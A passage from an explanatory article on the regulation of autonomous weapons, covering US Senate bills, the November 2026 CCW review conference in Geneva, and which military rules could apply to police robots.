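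Several senators had proposed their own rules. Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a designated human commander to have the final say over force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would also require a new review whenever someone materially changes a weapon's AI, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). Elissa Slotkin introduced another bill, and Mark Kelly introduced one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate committee used much of Kelly's text.

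These are rules for the Pentagon, so a city police department would not have to follow them. The HALO Act comes closest to domestic policing. It would ban using AI to monitor people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, and would extend that ban to the military's support for other federal agencies. But it would set no standard for a police robot's use of force. A police department could still adopt the Senate's requirements. The register of near misses would be especially useful, since police robots are hard to judge partly because nobody collects such records.

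### Geneva, November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Governments add a protocol to it for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon.

The CCW's members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a standing group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023, governments gave the group the task to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of its chair's remarks at a preparatory meeting (United Nations,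 2026).

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed account of the conference documents, lists the elements, which are fairly close to what a careful police department might want. Under these elements, governments should operate the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and they can't transfer responsibility to a machine. The elements don't include the two bans that the ICRC wants. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law and had left out even the ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for it.

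Some governments didn't want even these principles to create new duties. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said in September that the report's references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing law and shouldn't be read as requiring constant human control.

The next step was the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The joint appeal, in the text published by the ICRC, had called the conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

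The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that such a document would be easier to update as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028.

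Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the third proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark wording that governments haven't agreed on. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account is second-hand because the meeting was closed, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more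 talks* (2026) also reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling what kind. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. They will recommend whether governments should adopt the text as a binding protocol, but any government can block that recommendation too.

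Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but admitted that the glass could be seen as half empty. Campaigners saw little in it. It is a small step forward from 2023, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself and not just a list of elements. The missing words matter less than the consensus rule, which would have let Russia or the United States refuse the result two years later even if the mandate had been to "negotiate".

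Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, when they signed their own treaty without the United States, Russia or China.

### Were the police part of the talks?

Policing was essentially outside the scope of the Geneva talks. The CCW deals with armed conflict, and its members amended it in 2001 to say that it doesn't apply to riots and other internal disturbances. The new mandate covers how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how to put it into practice. The word "lethal" in the group's title narrows the subject further, since a manufacturer could argue that a robot with a net or a Taser isn't a lethal weapon.

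The experts' drafts show some signs of disagreement about this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December, begins its definition with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets. The rest of the definition describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. That description would fit a police robot, but the bracketed words would exclude it.

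Human Rights Watch has pushed hardest to bring policing into the debate on autonomous weapons. In January, its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) recommended deleting "lethal" and adding a ban on systems that target people. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed a draft phrase about complying "with applicable international law, in particular IHL" (the law of war), because it leaves room for human rights law. This is a modest gain, since the phrase restates duties governments already have and adds no new rule for police.

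The ICRC's proposals concern armed conflict, but it warns in the working paper that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, once they exist, may spread to law enforcement, where they would probably be incompatible with human rights law. A ban in war would then indirectly help reduce police use, since fewer companies would develop the weapons. The ban on tear gas in war left a large police market intact, however, so this effect may be limited.

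A treaty made outside the CCW could cover the police explicitly. Human Rights Watch wants governments to negotiate a treaty that applies in all circumstances, in a forum where they can decide by vote. The mine ban treaty is a useful model, because its members promised never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which includes peacetime. But a broader treaty might lose some votes, because a government that would give up autonomous weapons in war might still want a robot to guard its power stations.

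### What police rules could borrow

Legislators who want rules for the police can copy the suitable parts of the law on military weapons without waiting for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. One of the most useful parts is the legal review of new weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Police forces have no equally firm treaty duty, although under the UN's Basic Principles governments should evaluate less-lethal weapons carefully.

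A police review would need a different test, because an army can approve a weapon that is lawful only in open desert and use it only there, while a police robot goes wherever somebody calls for help. Reviewers would have to ask how it behaves in a crowded station or a dark flat. Schiff's idea of a new review after major changes to the AI would suit the police too, because a software update could change whom every robot in a city selects.

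| Proposal for weapons of war | Does it carry over to policing? |
| --- | --- |
| Definition: a system that selects and engages a target by itself | Yes, without the word "lethal" and the limit to armed conflict |
| Human control | Yes, but someone must judge each person, and approving an attack in general isn't enough |
| Limits on place and time | Yes at a fenced site at night, but they help little in a public place |
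| Ban on targeting people | Yes, and it would forbid nearly all autonomous police force, so the law must say whether barriers and gentle pushes count |
| Limit to objects that are military by nature | No, because police force is almost always meant for people |
| Weapons review before use | Yes, with tests of necessity and bystander harm, and again after major software changes |
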